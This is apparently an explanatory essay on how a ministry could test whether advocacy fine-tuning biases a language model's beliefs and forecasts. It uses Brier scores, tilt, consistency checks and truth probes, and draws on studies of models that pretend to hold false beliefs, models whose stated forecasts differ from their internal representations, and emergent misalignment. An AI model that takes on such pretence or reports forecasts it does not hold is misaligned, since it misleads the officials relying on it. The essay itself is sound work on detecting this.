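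A model can answer consistently while only role-playing. When Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that a false fact was true, it kept up the pretence well on open questions and when choosing between the true and false versions. It did poorly only when they also told it to scrutinize its own reasoning. Questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean gave the same results as English ones, both for models with the false fact in the prompt and for models trained on English documents. So drift that persists in another language doesn't depend on memorized phrases, but it could still be role-play.

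Advocacy fine-tuning may amount to a permanent instruction to pretend, stored in the weights instead of the prompt. The minister's model could therefore give answers it doesn't believe even if nobody tells it to pretend, whereas an ordinary model normally answers a direct question using what it believes.

A better response is for the ministry to tell the original model to pretend that A's account of the dispute is true, then give it every test. Only the tests it fails can count as evidence of belief, though the ones it passes still show what the minister would receive. Judging by these results, the tests it fails will mostly be challenges. Even those aren't conclusive, because a more obedient model might keep pretending under scrutiny.

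A model may also drop a claim that it believed before the challenge, either because being told that its training was false is a reason to reconsider or because it gives in to whoever spoke last. The ministry should therefore put the same challenges to the control model, and include claims that favour B and undisputed claims as well as claims that favour A. If the trained model gives up the other claims as easily as the control does but defends the claims that favour A harder, the training has made those claims in particular more robust.

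The pretending experiment also suggests a way to train advocates. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations whose system prompt called the facts false and told the model to pretend otherwise. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer held the false beliefs. Warnings that the documents were false, without an instruction to pretend, protected it only against the egregious facts. If advocacy works the same way, the ministry would do better to train its model in conversations that ask it to act as A's counsel than to put disclaimers on its white papers. It would still have to check whether the model's own beliefs had changed, because Wu and colleagues found that presenting reactions as someone else's thoughts weakened the trained belief but left most of it in place.

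### What a fall from 0.70 to 0.25 allows

Suppose the ministry repeats its questions with the model in the role of a neutral analyst, and the drift falls from 0.70 to 0.25 (both figures are invented). If the intervals for the 0.25 and for the fall of 0.45 both exclude zero, this result rules out two simple explanations. The drift would have stayed at 0.70 if it came only from a change of belief that affected both framings equally, and it would have fallen to zero if it came only from a habit tied to the original way of asking.

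Several explanations are still possible. The most natural is that the belief has moved by 0.25 and that a habit of speaking for A adds 0.45 when nobody assigns a role. But the belief may not have moved at all, in which case the 0.25 comes from the same habit affecting the model's answers in the analyst role.

The belief could also have moved by the full 0.70. The model may answer more cautiously about everything in the analyst role, so that any belief affects its answers less. This would explain the result if b_f in the analyst role were about 36% (0.25/0.70) of its value without a role. The ministry can test this on the control model with questions whose answers it knows. If the analyst role also shrinks the gap in log-odds between true and false claims to about 36% of its size without a role, caution alone could account for the fall, whereas an unchanged gap would rule out this explanation.

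The instruction to be neutral could also make the trained model lean back toward B, because it has learned to associate the dispute with advocacy and corrects for it. The belief would then have moved by more than 0.25. The adviser to B and the private bettor are useful here because neither is told to be neutral. If the drift is also about 0.25 in both, the belief has probably changed modestly. If it is near zero in both, the analyst's 0.25 is probably a leftover habit.

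The role makes a practical difference whichever reading is right. On a question where the control model gives even odds, the trained model gives A about 67% when asked without a role and about 56% when asked as an analyst.

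## Scoring forecasts for accuracy, calibration and tilt

The ministry can't look up who fished the reef first, so it can't tell whether 56% or 67% is the better answer. A forecast is easier to judge. If the model gives a 67% chance that the tribunal will accept jurisdiction by the end of next year, everyone will know by then whether it did. One outcome proves little, but a live dispute generates many questions, such as whether B's coast guard will detain a trawler from A before March, whether the mediator will publish a map, and whether a neighbouring state will side with B in a UN vote. If the model's forecasts are tilted toward A, A will do worse than forecast over several hundred such questions.

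AI forecasts are now good enough that a minister might reasonably rely on them. FutureEval, a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, compares AI systems with people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points. Four professionals still outscored every bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records.

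Diplomatic questions may be harder than average. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, asked leading models about the war in the Middle East as it unfolded. The models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics involving many actors, and most of the ministry's questions would be about that kind of politics.

### Three things to score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes:

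$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Here p_i is the forecast for question i, and y_i is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

To see what a score is made of, group the questions by forecast. Let group k contain n_k questions with forecast p_k, let o_k be the share of those events that happened, and let ō be the share that happened over all questions. Then

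$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\bar o(1-\bar o)$$

The calibration term is zero if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other forecast. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, and higher resolution lowers the score. The last term depends only on the questions.

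Scoring forecasts on calibration alone can reward useless ones. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. Giving each a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. Giving 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the others is worse calibrated, because 20% of the front-runners won rather than 10%. But the second set is more useful and has a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099).

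Neither the Brier score nor its parts give the direction of an error. For that the ministry needs the tilt. It codes every question so that y_i = 1 means the outcome that favours Country A, turns the forecasts round to match, and calculates

$$\text{tilt}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)$$

A tilt of +0.07 means that the forecasts gave A's preferred outcomes 7 percentage points more, on average, than they deserved.

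The coding by side matters because a calibration chart based on "yes" and "no" can hide the tilt completely. Suppose that "yes" favours A in half the questions and B in the other half, and that the model always leans 7 points toward A. When it answers 50%, events that favour A happen 43% of the time and events that favour B happen 57% of the time. The combined rate is 50%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score still gets worse, but the loss appears as poorer resolution, which an evaluator could easily attribute to hard questions.

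### Choosing questions

The ministry should write its questions before anyone runs the models. People who will not see the forecasts should decide which side each outcome favours. The ministry should also name the source that will settle each question. Without a named source, if A and B disagree about whether a patrol boat entered disputed waters, the ministry could settle the question in its own favour, which would make a tilted model look accurate.

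Every question needs a deadline that falls before the scoring date. Paleka and colleagues cite a question asking whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, in a dataset limited to questions that had already been resolved. A "no" couldn't have been known until 2036, so the question could only be in the dataset if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of that dataset had been resolved early in this way. The same bias would arise if the ministry asked whether A and B will sign a treaty by 2030 and, a year later, scored whichever questions had an answer. The sample would include only the treaties that had been signed.

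Writing questions from news reports after the events is also risky, because the news mostly covers things that happened and the questions can be absurdly specific. One dataset included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, and Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of its questions were ones nobody would have asked beforehand.

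A large number of questions doesn't guarantee variety. In an early version of ForecastBench, a widely used benchmark, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflict. If the ministry generated hundreds of questions about weekly coast guard patrols, it would measure the model's views on patrols precisely but learn little about its views on arbitration.

The mix of questions also affects the Brier score. A forecaster who always gives the correct base rate scores 0.25 on events with a 50% chance and 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance. The ministry can't compare Brier scores from different sets of questions, so all its models have to forecast the same questions.

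### Outcomes the model already knows

If a model's training data reports an outcome, the model's answer isn't a forecast. The cleanest solution is to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes. If the ministry can't wait, it has to use past events from after the models' training data ends, and that end date is less certain than it seems. Paleka and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 denied knowledge of a November 2023 meeting between Biden and Xi, but gave the meeting's date after a prompt stated that its knowledge ran to November. The model may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. It is sensible to use only events from at least a few months after the stated cutoff.

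Advocacy fine-tuning creates a further problem because it adds newer text. If A's latest white paper mentions that B rejected a mediator in June, fine-tuning on it gives the model that information even if the original model's cutoff was earlier. The cutoff for all the models is therefore the date of the latest document in any of the training sets.

The usual check for leaks, comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff, doesn't work well. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, applied it to five leading models using only questions resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the outcomes could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, by as much as 0.061 in Brier score, probably because models legitimately know more about the period just after their training ended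 than about later months. Zhang and Stadie prove that no amount of such data is enough to distinguish this advantage from a leak.Omparison with a model known to be free of leaks can distinguish them, if that model's knowledge goes stale in the same way.

Leaks would also hide tilt. Zhang and Stadie model a partial leak as a pull from the honest forecast toward the outcome:

$$p=(1-w)\,p_{\text{honest}}+w\,y$$

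where w is 0 with no leak and 1 if the model knows the answer. Subtracting y from both sides shows that every error shrinks by the factor 1 − w, so the tilt does too. At w = 0.5, a 7-point tilt would measure only 3.5 points. The error in the Brier score shrinks by (1 − w)², so the same half-leak removes three quarters of it. A ministry that tested its model on half-remembered events would get an excellent Brier score and conclude that the training had done little harm.

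### The same information for every model

Paleka and colleagues call relevant, up-to-date information critical to a good forecasting system. So if the trained model could search the web and the control model couldn't, the comparison could measure the value of searching instead of the effect of the training.

Search engines are also unreliable for past questions, because later events can influence the ranking of results even when a date filter excludes later pages. When Paleka and colleagues limited a search for "wuhan" to pages from before December 2018, the results gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, probably because the ranking reflected people's interest in it since the pandemic.

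A simple alternative is to give every model the same dossier. Li and colleagues did this for 11 moments in the first days of the war, which began after the models' training had ended. For each moment, they compiled news reports published up to then. They asked a total of 42 questions whose answers could later be checked. The ministry could save a similar dossier on the day it asks each question.

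I would also run the test again and let each model do its own searching, since the minister will probably use it that way. A trained model might search for evidence that A's claim is strong and find plenty. Drift in the first run, where the dossier is fixed, would show whether the model weighs the same evidence differently, and any extra drift in the second run would come from what it chose to read. The ministry should keep prediction markets and published crowd forecasts out of both runs, because a model that copies the crowd's 55% will show no tilt, even if it would have given 65% on its own.

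### A worked example with 300 questions

Suppose the ministry collects 300 questions that have since been resolved. The original and control models are both calibrated, each with a Brier score of 0.180, and the trained model's forecasts are 7 percentage points more favourable to A. These numbers are invented. The 7-point shift is close to the drift in the last section's neutral analyst role, where a question at even odds moved to about 56%.

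If every forecast moves by exactly 7 points, the change in the squared error on one question is

$$(p+0.07-y)^2-(p-y)^2=0.07^2+0.14\,(p-y)$$

For a calibrated model, the average of p − y is zero, so the second term is zero and the expected Brier score rises by 0.07² = 0.0049, from 0.180 to about 0.185. This increase is about a third the size of the improvement that Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) achieved in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, where they lowered a GPT-5.1 forecaster's score on ForecastBench from 0.152 to 0.138.

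The second term averages out in expectation but makes the result noisy. The standard deviation of p − y is √0.180 = 0.424, so the standard deviation of the change on one question is 0.14 × 0.424 = 0.059. Over 300 questions, the standard error is

$$\frac{0.059}{\sqrt{300}}=0.0034$$

and the expected rise of 0.0049 is only about 1.4 standard errors. The ministry would have roughly a 30% chance of getting a significant result. For an 80% chance, the rise has to be 2.8 standard errors, which takes

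$$n=\left(\frac{2.8\times0.0594}{0.0049}\right)^2\approx1{,}150$$

questions. The other two measures need far fewer.

| Measure | Expected result | Standard error with 300 questions | Result in standard errors | Questions for 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in Brier score | 0.0049 | 0.0034 | 1.4 | about 1,150 |
| Tilt against outcomes | 7 points | 2.4 points | 2.9 | about 290 |
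| Paired shift from the control's forecasts | 7 points | 0.6 points | 12 | about 16 |

The tilt against outcomes compares the trained model's forecasts with what happened. Its standard error is 0.424/√300, or 2.4 points, because each outcome is either 0 or 1 and chance still has a large effect on the average of 300.

The paired shift is the trained model's forecast minus the control's on the same question, averaged over all the questions. The table assumes that these differences have a standard deviation of 10 points, which gives a standard error of 10/√300, or about 0.6 points. The paired shift equals the drift in tilt, because subtracting the control's tilt from the trained model's cancels the outcomes. The ministry can therefore measure the drift on the day the models make their forecasts, without waiting for the outcomes.

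A paired shift of 12 standard errors shows beyond reasonable doubt that the forecasts have moved toward A, but judging whether they have moved too far still requires the outcomes. If the original model had been tilted 7 points toward B, the same training would have removed the tilt and improved the Brier score by 0.0049.

The standard deviation of 10 points complicates the Brier calculation, which assumed that every forecast moved by the same amount. Zhang and Stadie show that any change in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcomes makes the expected score worse. If the scatter comes entirely from the trained model and is unrelated to the outcomes, it adds 0.10² = 0.010, and the total rise is 0.0149. The ministry would probably notice a rise of that size, which is about 2.4 standard errors. But two thirds of it would come from erratic forecasting, and the ministry couldn't tell from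 the score that the rest came from a shift in A's favour. If the scatter is ordinary noise that affects both models equally, it worsens both scores by the same amount and the expected difference is still 0.0049.

These standard errors also assume that the questions are independent, which they won't be. If a summit collapses, dozens of forecasts about fishing permits, patrols and votes may go wrong together. If the 300 questions hold only as much information as 100 independent ones, the tilt against outcomes falls from 2.9 to about 1.7 standard errors and is no longer significant, while the paired shift falls from 12 to 7. The ministry should calculate its standard errors by topic, as with stated answers, and spread its questions over events that don't all depend on the same negotiation.

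A serious one-sided shift can therefore have little effect on the overall Brier score. A rise from 0.180 to 0.185 looks negligible, and with 300 questions it could easily be chance. But if A's true chance of winning a case is between 43% and 50%, the trained model would forecast that A is more likely to win than lose, and a ministry that goes to arbitration whenever the forecast is above 50% would take the case to the tribunal. How large a tilt is acceptable depends on decisions like this one and can't be determined from a Brier score.

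### Checking forecasts against each other

Some faults in a forecaster can be found before any outcome is known, because its forecasts contradict each other. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) test for such contradictions with ten kinds of check. They generate logically related questions, ask the model each one separately, and see whether the answers obey the rules of probability.

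The simplest check is negation. The probability that A wins and the probability that A doesn't win have to add up to 100%. Another check uses conditional probability:

$$P(\text{A files and the tribunal accepts})=P(\text{A files})\times P(\text{the tribunal accepts, given that A files})$$

If the model gives A a 60% chance of filing and the tribunal a 50% chance of accepting the case once A has filed, its forecasts are coherent only if it gives a 30% chance to both happening.

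To measure how bad a contradiction is, Paleka and colleagues treat the forecasts as prices in a betting market. A trader can move the price of an event from p to a new value p′. The trader's profit is log(p′/p) if the event happens and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, and a negative result is a loss. The arbitrage measure is the largest profit the trader can guarantee on all the related questions together, whatever happens. Coherent forecasts leave no guaranteed profit. For an event with forecast a and its negation with forecast b, the measure comes to

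$$V=-2\log\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right)$$

Suppose the model gives A a 62% chance of winning and, in a separate conversation, a 48% chance of not winning. The total is 110%, and

$$V=-2\log\left(\sqrt{0.62\times0.52}+\sqrt{0.38\times0.48}\right)=-2\log(0.5678+0.4271)\approx0.010$$

The trader makes this profit by moving the two prices to about 57% and 43%. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if it scores 0.01 or more, so this one just fails. The conditional example, where the forecast is 40% but the other answers imply 30%, scores about 0.011 on their formula for that check.

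Now suppose advocacy fine-tuning moves the model from even odds to 67% for A winning and 33% for A not winning. Then

$$V=-2\log\left(\sqrt{0.67\times0.67}+\sqrt{0.33\times0.33}\right)=-2\log(1)=0$$

The model now favours A by 17 points more than before, but its forecasts still pass the check. They will pass the other checks too if training has shifted all the related forecasts to match, because these checks detect incoherence and biased forecasts can be coherent.

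The ministry can still use them to learn about the training. If the model gives A a 67% chance of winning but still gives a 50% chance of A not winning, V is 0.030. The training would then have shifted the forecast for only one wording of the question. The ministry should compare the trained model's violations with the control's, because ordinary models often break these rules. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the stronger reasoning models of 2024, failed more than half of the negation checks.

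Coherence is somewhat related to accuracy. Across the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, violations of the conditional check had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so it is a poor guide to accuracy. When they corrected a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more coherent on the checks they had corrected for, but not reliably more accurate.

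Later work has mostly supported this distinction between coherence and accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's return the next day would fall within various ranges, then calculated the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. This measure of incoherence varied about a hundredfold across the models, while their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence and 32 in Brier score. The more coherent models still tended to be more accurate. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make a model ten times less coherent, which is another reason to keep the prompts identical across models.

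Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to reconcile GPT-5.1's forecasts on related questions by reading the reasoning behind each forecast. This reduced contradictions by 82 to 90% and the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score fell by only 2.7%. Asking a language model with no special training to reconcile the forecasts removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse.

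How often models fail depends on the test and on their training. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on its two consistency checks. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a result in which rewarding a model for accurate forecasts also reduced its violations on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark. Advocacy fine-tuning rewards something else, so there is no reason to expect the same benefit.

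### Damage from ordinary fine-tuning

A worse Brier score after advocacy fine-tuning may be unrelated to the advocacy. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on facts about 200 invented authors. They then gave it TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and asked how confident it was in each answer. Standard fine-tuning raised the Brier score of these confidence ratings by 14.7 points, or 0.147 on the scale used here. Training only a small LoRA adapter did not prevent this, and raised the score by 14.9 points.

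That is 30 times the 0.0049 in the example, from training that involved no advocacy. Prashant and colleagues present it as a loss of calibration, but some of it must come from wrong answers, since accuracy on the same test fell by 13.9 points. The model was small, and confidence in an answer isn't the same as a forecast. Still, if the ministry compared its trained model only with the original, this kind of damage could hide the tilt's effect on the Brier score.

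Prashant and colleagues reduced the damage by taking smaller training steps when the model was predicting the training text badly. The model learned the new facts about as well, and its Brier score rose by 9.1 points instead of 14.7. A ministry could try the same method, as long as it also used it for the control model.

The direction of the change is hard to predict. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 216 combinations of model, task and confidence score, such as the average probability of the words in an answer. Fine-tuning made the scores a worse guide to answer quality in 112 combinations and a better one in 104. The study measured how well the scores ranked good answers above bad ones, not whether events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. But it suggests that the ministry has to measure the effect of fine-tuning in its own control model, because it can't take a standard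 correction from somebody else's experiment.

Coding the questions by side usually makes it possible to tell general damage from tilt. An overconfident model turns 70% into 80% and 30% into 20%. Its Brier score gets worse, but if the questions are balanced between A and B, these errors roughly cancel and the tilt stays near zero. A tilted model raises both forecasts, turning 70% into 77% and 30% into 37%. A model can have both faults, so the ministry should report the calibration part and the tilt separately for each model.

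### Forecasts the model doesn't hold

The Brier score is designed to reward honesty. If a forecaster thinks an event has probability q but reports r, the expected score is

$$q(1-q)+(r-q)^2$$

which is lowest when r = q. Exaggerating by 7 points costs 0.0049 on average, the same figure as before. But the penalty only matters to a forecaster that cares about its score, and a model trained to be persuasive has a habit pulling the other way.

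Even people who care about their scores don't always report what they think. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who chose answers to maximize the chance of coming first rather than to make each one as accurate as possible. If a dozen questions all depend on one election, betting everything on one candidate gives a better chance of first place than reporting honest uncertainty does. The ministry could have a similar problem if it trains several models and keeps the one with the best forecasting score, since that model may have made extreme forecasts about the summit that happened to be right.

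The logical checks don't solve the problem, because a model can misreport coherently. Andrews and Sarkar stress that coherence is a property of a model's responses, and those responses may not match its beliefs. Suppose one trained model represents A's chance as 60% but says 67%, and another represents it as 67% and says so. Both will have the same Brier score, calibration and tilt.

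## Reading truth probes on the original and the trained model

A model can forecast one probability while representing another, so the ministry also needs to look at the model's internal computations. A truth probe isn't precise enough to distinguish 60% from 67%, but it can measure whether training has moved A's claims closer to statements the model represents as plainly true.

### How a truth probe works

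A language model processes text in layers, and for every token each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. In Llama 3.3 70B the list has 8,192 numbers, so a token's activations are a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions. A linear probe is a direction in that space. A statement's raw score is how far its point lies along that direction, and the probe works if true statements score higher than false ones.

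Later researchers often use the method and data from Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), though it was not the first paper to train such probes. Marks and Tegmark started with simple, undisputed statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means or which of two numbers is larger. They also used negated versions. Without those, a probe can learn that "Beijing" and "China" go together, which is a poor guide to truth when a sentence contains "not".

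Next they looked for the activations to read. They gave the model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether it was true. Then they replaced the activations, one token and one layer at a time, with those from the same sentence about Toronto. If a swap pushed the answer from "FALSE" toward "TRUE", the swapped activations affected the judgement. Swaps had the largest effect at the city's name, the end of the sentence and the last token before the answer. The activations at the end of the sentence seem to summarize the whole statement, so Marks and Tegmark read the activations at the full stop.

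The simplest probe is the difference between two averages:

$$\theta=\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}},\qquad r=\theta\cdot x$$

Here μ_true and μ_false are the average activations of the true and false training statements, x is the activations of the statement being scored, and r is its raw score. A common alternative, logistic regression, finds the weights that best predict the labels. In larger models the two methods classify new statements about equally well, but the difference of averages has more influence on the model's answers. When Marks and Tegmark added the difference of averages to the activations of false Spanish translations, LLaMA-2-13B went 85% of the way to treating them like true ones, compared with 33% for the logistic regression direction. Both probes were trained on statements about cities, so the direction wasn't specific to translations.

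To validate a probe, Marks and Tegmark trained it on 80% of the statements, tested it on the other 20%, and then tested it on different subjects. In the two larger models, probes trained on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy. But a probe that works on cities and numbers may fail on treaties. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that models have some truth directions that work across many subjects and others that work only for one kind of truth, such as ethical or fictional truth. The ministry should therefore also test its probe on undisputed statements about the history, law and geography of A and B.

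The choice of layer matters too. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on 800 true and 800 false statements, and compared layers by holding out each dataset in turn and testing the probe on it. In Llama 3.3 70B, layer 30 did well on plain text. When they put statements in the chat format, the probe did no better than chance at ranking true statements above false ones at layers 24 to 30, but at layer 56 it scored a random true statement above a random false one 92% of the time. The ministry should choose its layer on the original model, using the format of the real test, and write the choice into its preregistered plan.

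### Putting two models on one scale

Raw scores have no fixed zero. When Sturgeon and colleagues used a prompt to make Llama play a historical figure, the raw scores of plainly true statements fell by an average of 2.38 and those of egregiously false ones by 1.99. A drop of that size says little about any single claim. The remedy is to measure each claim against the average true and false statements in the same model:

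$$s=\frac{r-m_{\text{false}}}{m_{\text{true}}-m_{\text{false}}}$$

Here m_false and m_true are the average raw scores of known false and known true statements, so those averages become 0 and 1. These are the ministry's numbers for a typical statement from A's case, all invented:

| | Original model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average false statement, raw | −2 | −1 |
| Average true statement, raw | +3 | +3 |
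| Statement from A's case, raw | −1.5 | −0.44 |
| Statement from A's case, rescaled | (−1.5 + 2)/5 = 0.10 | (−0.44 + 1)/4 = 0.14 |

The probe lift is 0.14 − 0.10 = +0.04. If the ministry had kept the original model's scale, the trained model's statement would have scored (−0.44 + 2)/5 = 0.31, an apparent lift of 0.21. Most of that rise was unrelated to A's case, because the average score for false statements rose too.

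Suppose the 95% interval for the lift runs from −0.01 to +0.09 (also invented). This is compatible with no lift and with a lift twice the estimate. To get the drift, the ministry still has to subtract the control model's lift on the same statements. The known true and false statements that set the scale should have nothing to do with A, B or the sea, since advocacy fine-tuning might move the probe's readings on statements about those subjects.

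The change in a probe score is more informative than its level, and a score of 0.10 doesn't mean a 10% chance that the claim is true. The original model gave roughly even odds when asked directly about A's claims, yet the probe scores a typical one close to the average falsehood. A probe trained on plain facts won't necessarily score a disputed claim halfway between true and false.

### When training turns the truth direction

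Fine-tuning changes the weights that produce the activations, so the direction that best separates true from false statements in the original model may not be the best one in the trained model. Researchers usually measure how far the direction has rotated by the cosine of the angle between the two models' probe directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions have a cosine close to 0.

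Training doesn't always change a model's truth direction much. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with their chat versions and found highly similar truth directions. The pretrained model's direction could also steer the chat model's judgements. But Sturgeon and colleagues found cosines of only 0.35 to 0.58 between the truth directions before and after training in three models trained on bad medical advice.

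The ministry should therefore score every statement twice, once with the original probe and once with a probe retrained on the trained model's activations for the same labelled statements.

| Original probe | Retrained probe | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lift | Lift | A's claims have moved toward truth along the direction the original model already used |
| No lift | Lift | The truth direction has turned and A's claims have moved along the new one, or the scale has changed, or the new probe is picking up the topic |
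| Lift | No lift | Falsehoods in general have moved along the old direction, or that direction no longer tracks truth well |
| No lift | No lift | Training has not detectably moved A's claims |

Sturgeon and colleagues found that the original and retrained probes disagreed after a thorough form of character training. They measured how much more the probe scores rose for a historical character's false beliefs than for matched falsehoods. At layer 56 of Llama, the retrained probe gave +0.201 and the original probe only +0.04. To resolve the disagreement, they kept the original direction but recalculated the true and false averages in the trained model, which gave +0.39. The original probe's figure was low because its scale was outdated, not because the beliefs had not changed.

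They also checked whether the retrained probe was only detecting the topic. They found the direction that best separated the character's beliefs from other falsehoods, removed it from the activations and scored the statements again. In Llama, 61% of the effect remained. The ministry could do the same with the direction that separates claims favouring A from claims favouring B.

The cosine alone is a poor guide to whether an old probe still works. Ying and colleagues trained probes on different kinds of truth and tested how well each worked on the others' statements. The ordinary cosine accounted for 56% of the variation in performance, while a version that gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot accounted for 98%. The activations barely vary along most of the 8,192 dimensions, so two probes can point in different directions and still classify nearly every statement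 alike. The ministry should test the original probe on known facts in the trained model before it considers the cosine.

### Fifteen historical characters

Sturgeon and colleagues' experiment is the closest available guide to what these measurements might show after advocacy fine-tuning. They used 15 historical personas, of which ten were real people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Machiavelli, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they collected 120 false statements that the character would have believed. One of Darwin's was that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They matched these with 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Because both sets are false, a probe that simply scored all falsehoods higher after training would show no difference between them.

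They made the models adopt each character in four ways. Two involved no training: one used a prompt describing the character, and the other placed up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the conversation. Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers in the character's voice. Character training started from a short constitution for the character and used preference training to teach the model to follow it. The model was then trained on descriptions of itself as the character.

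For comparison, they included a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material makes a model misbehave much more widely. A Llama model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended prompts. They scored this model on a different set of false statements from the one used for the 15 characters.

There were two behavioural tests. In the challenge, the model's first reply already contained the false claim, and the user then asked whether it was sure, since many experts disagreed. In the reasoning test, the user asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

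| Training | Probe lift | Defended the claim under challenge | Reasoned consistently from the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, the model sounded like Darwin but mostly gave up Darwin's mistakes when challenged, often without leaving the role. The little commitment it showed was selective. It defended 14.2% of the character's false beliefs but only 0.5% of the matched falsehoods. By comparison, it defended 64.9% of true statements that the character would also have accepted. Character training made the model defend the false beliefs about as often as the misaligned model defended its own falsehoods, but with less than half the probe lift. An evaluator with only the behavioural results could have judged the two changes equally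 deep.

The rows aren't fully comparable. The 0.124 for character training equals the paper's figure for the rise beyond the matched falsehoods at layer 30. The 0.28 is from layer 56 and covers only falsehoods about historical atrocities and their perpetrators. The 56% and 82% cover 13 kinds of statement, including harmless errors about geography. The misaligned model defended false claims of every kind at high rates, and the kinds with the most lift were not clearly the ones it defended most, so some of its behaviour may be general stubbornness rather than belief in particular claims.

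There is better evidence that the probe measures something relevant in the persona models. Across 1,800 statements, the models were more likely to defend those with higher probe scores against the challenge. The share defended rose from about 7% at one standard deviation below the average score to 27% at one standard deviation above. The correlation was weak (0.21) but positive for 14 of the 15 characters, and it was 0.15 when the researchers used the change in a statement's score instead of the score itself.

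The lifts also vary a good deal between training runs. To rule out the amount of training as an explanation, Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama to play Ada Lovelace with the same settings and number of examples as the misaligned model. The lift was −0.03 with 4,000 examples and +0.17 with 7,049, compared with +0.18 and +0.44 for the misaligned models. Training on the larger amount of bad medical advice gave +0.28 in the main results but +0.44 here. The ministry's lift of +0.04, from one training run, is very small compared with differences like these.

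The paper gives two cosines between the original probe and probes retrained after persona fine-tuning. The first, 0.97, is for layer 30 and covers 30 characters, including fictional ones such as Gandalf. The second, 0.82, is for layer 56 and covers only the 15 historical characters. The paper contrasts the 0.97 with the misaligned Llama's 0.58, but that 0.58 comes from layer 56, so 0.82 is the fairer comparison. Persona fine-tuning still rotated the probe direction least, by about 35 degrees, against 55 for emergent misalignment. Character training rotated it most, by about 66 degrees (a cosine of 0.40), although it raised the scores of false claims less than emergent misalignment did. The amount of rotation therefore doesn't measure how much a model's beliefs have changed.

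### How far a character can stand in for an advocate

There are several reasons to doubt that advocacy fine-tuning will be as harmless as persona fine-tuning. If it were, the ministry could expect a model that argues for A but still represents the facts much as it did before.

The persona training data contained almost no arguments for the false beliefs. All 15 characters answered the same 300 questions, including who they were and which smells brought back memories. Darwin's answers taught the model to talk like Darwin without teaching it that the aether exists. By contrast, A's speeches and white papers would repeat the disputed claims, perhaps thousands of times.

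A historical character is also clearly distinct from the assistant. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that persona fine-tuning makes the model adopt a character it already contains, while emergent misalignment gives it a different worldview. This hypothesis fits their results, since the assistant gave the bad medical advice in its own voice. A ministry's advocate would probably speak as the assistant too. A's white papers look less like role-play than like the synthetic documents Slocum and colleagues used to make ordinary probes classify false facts as true.

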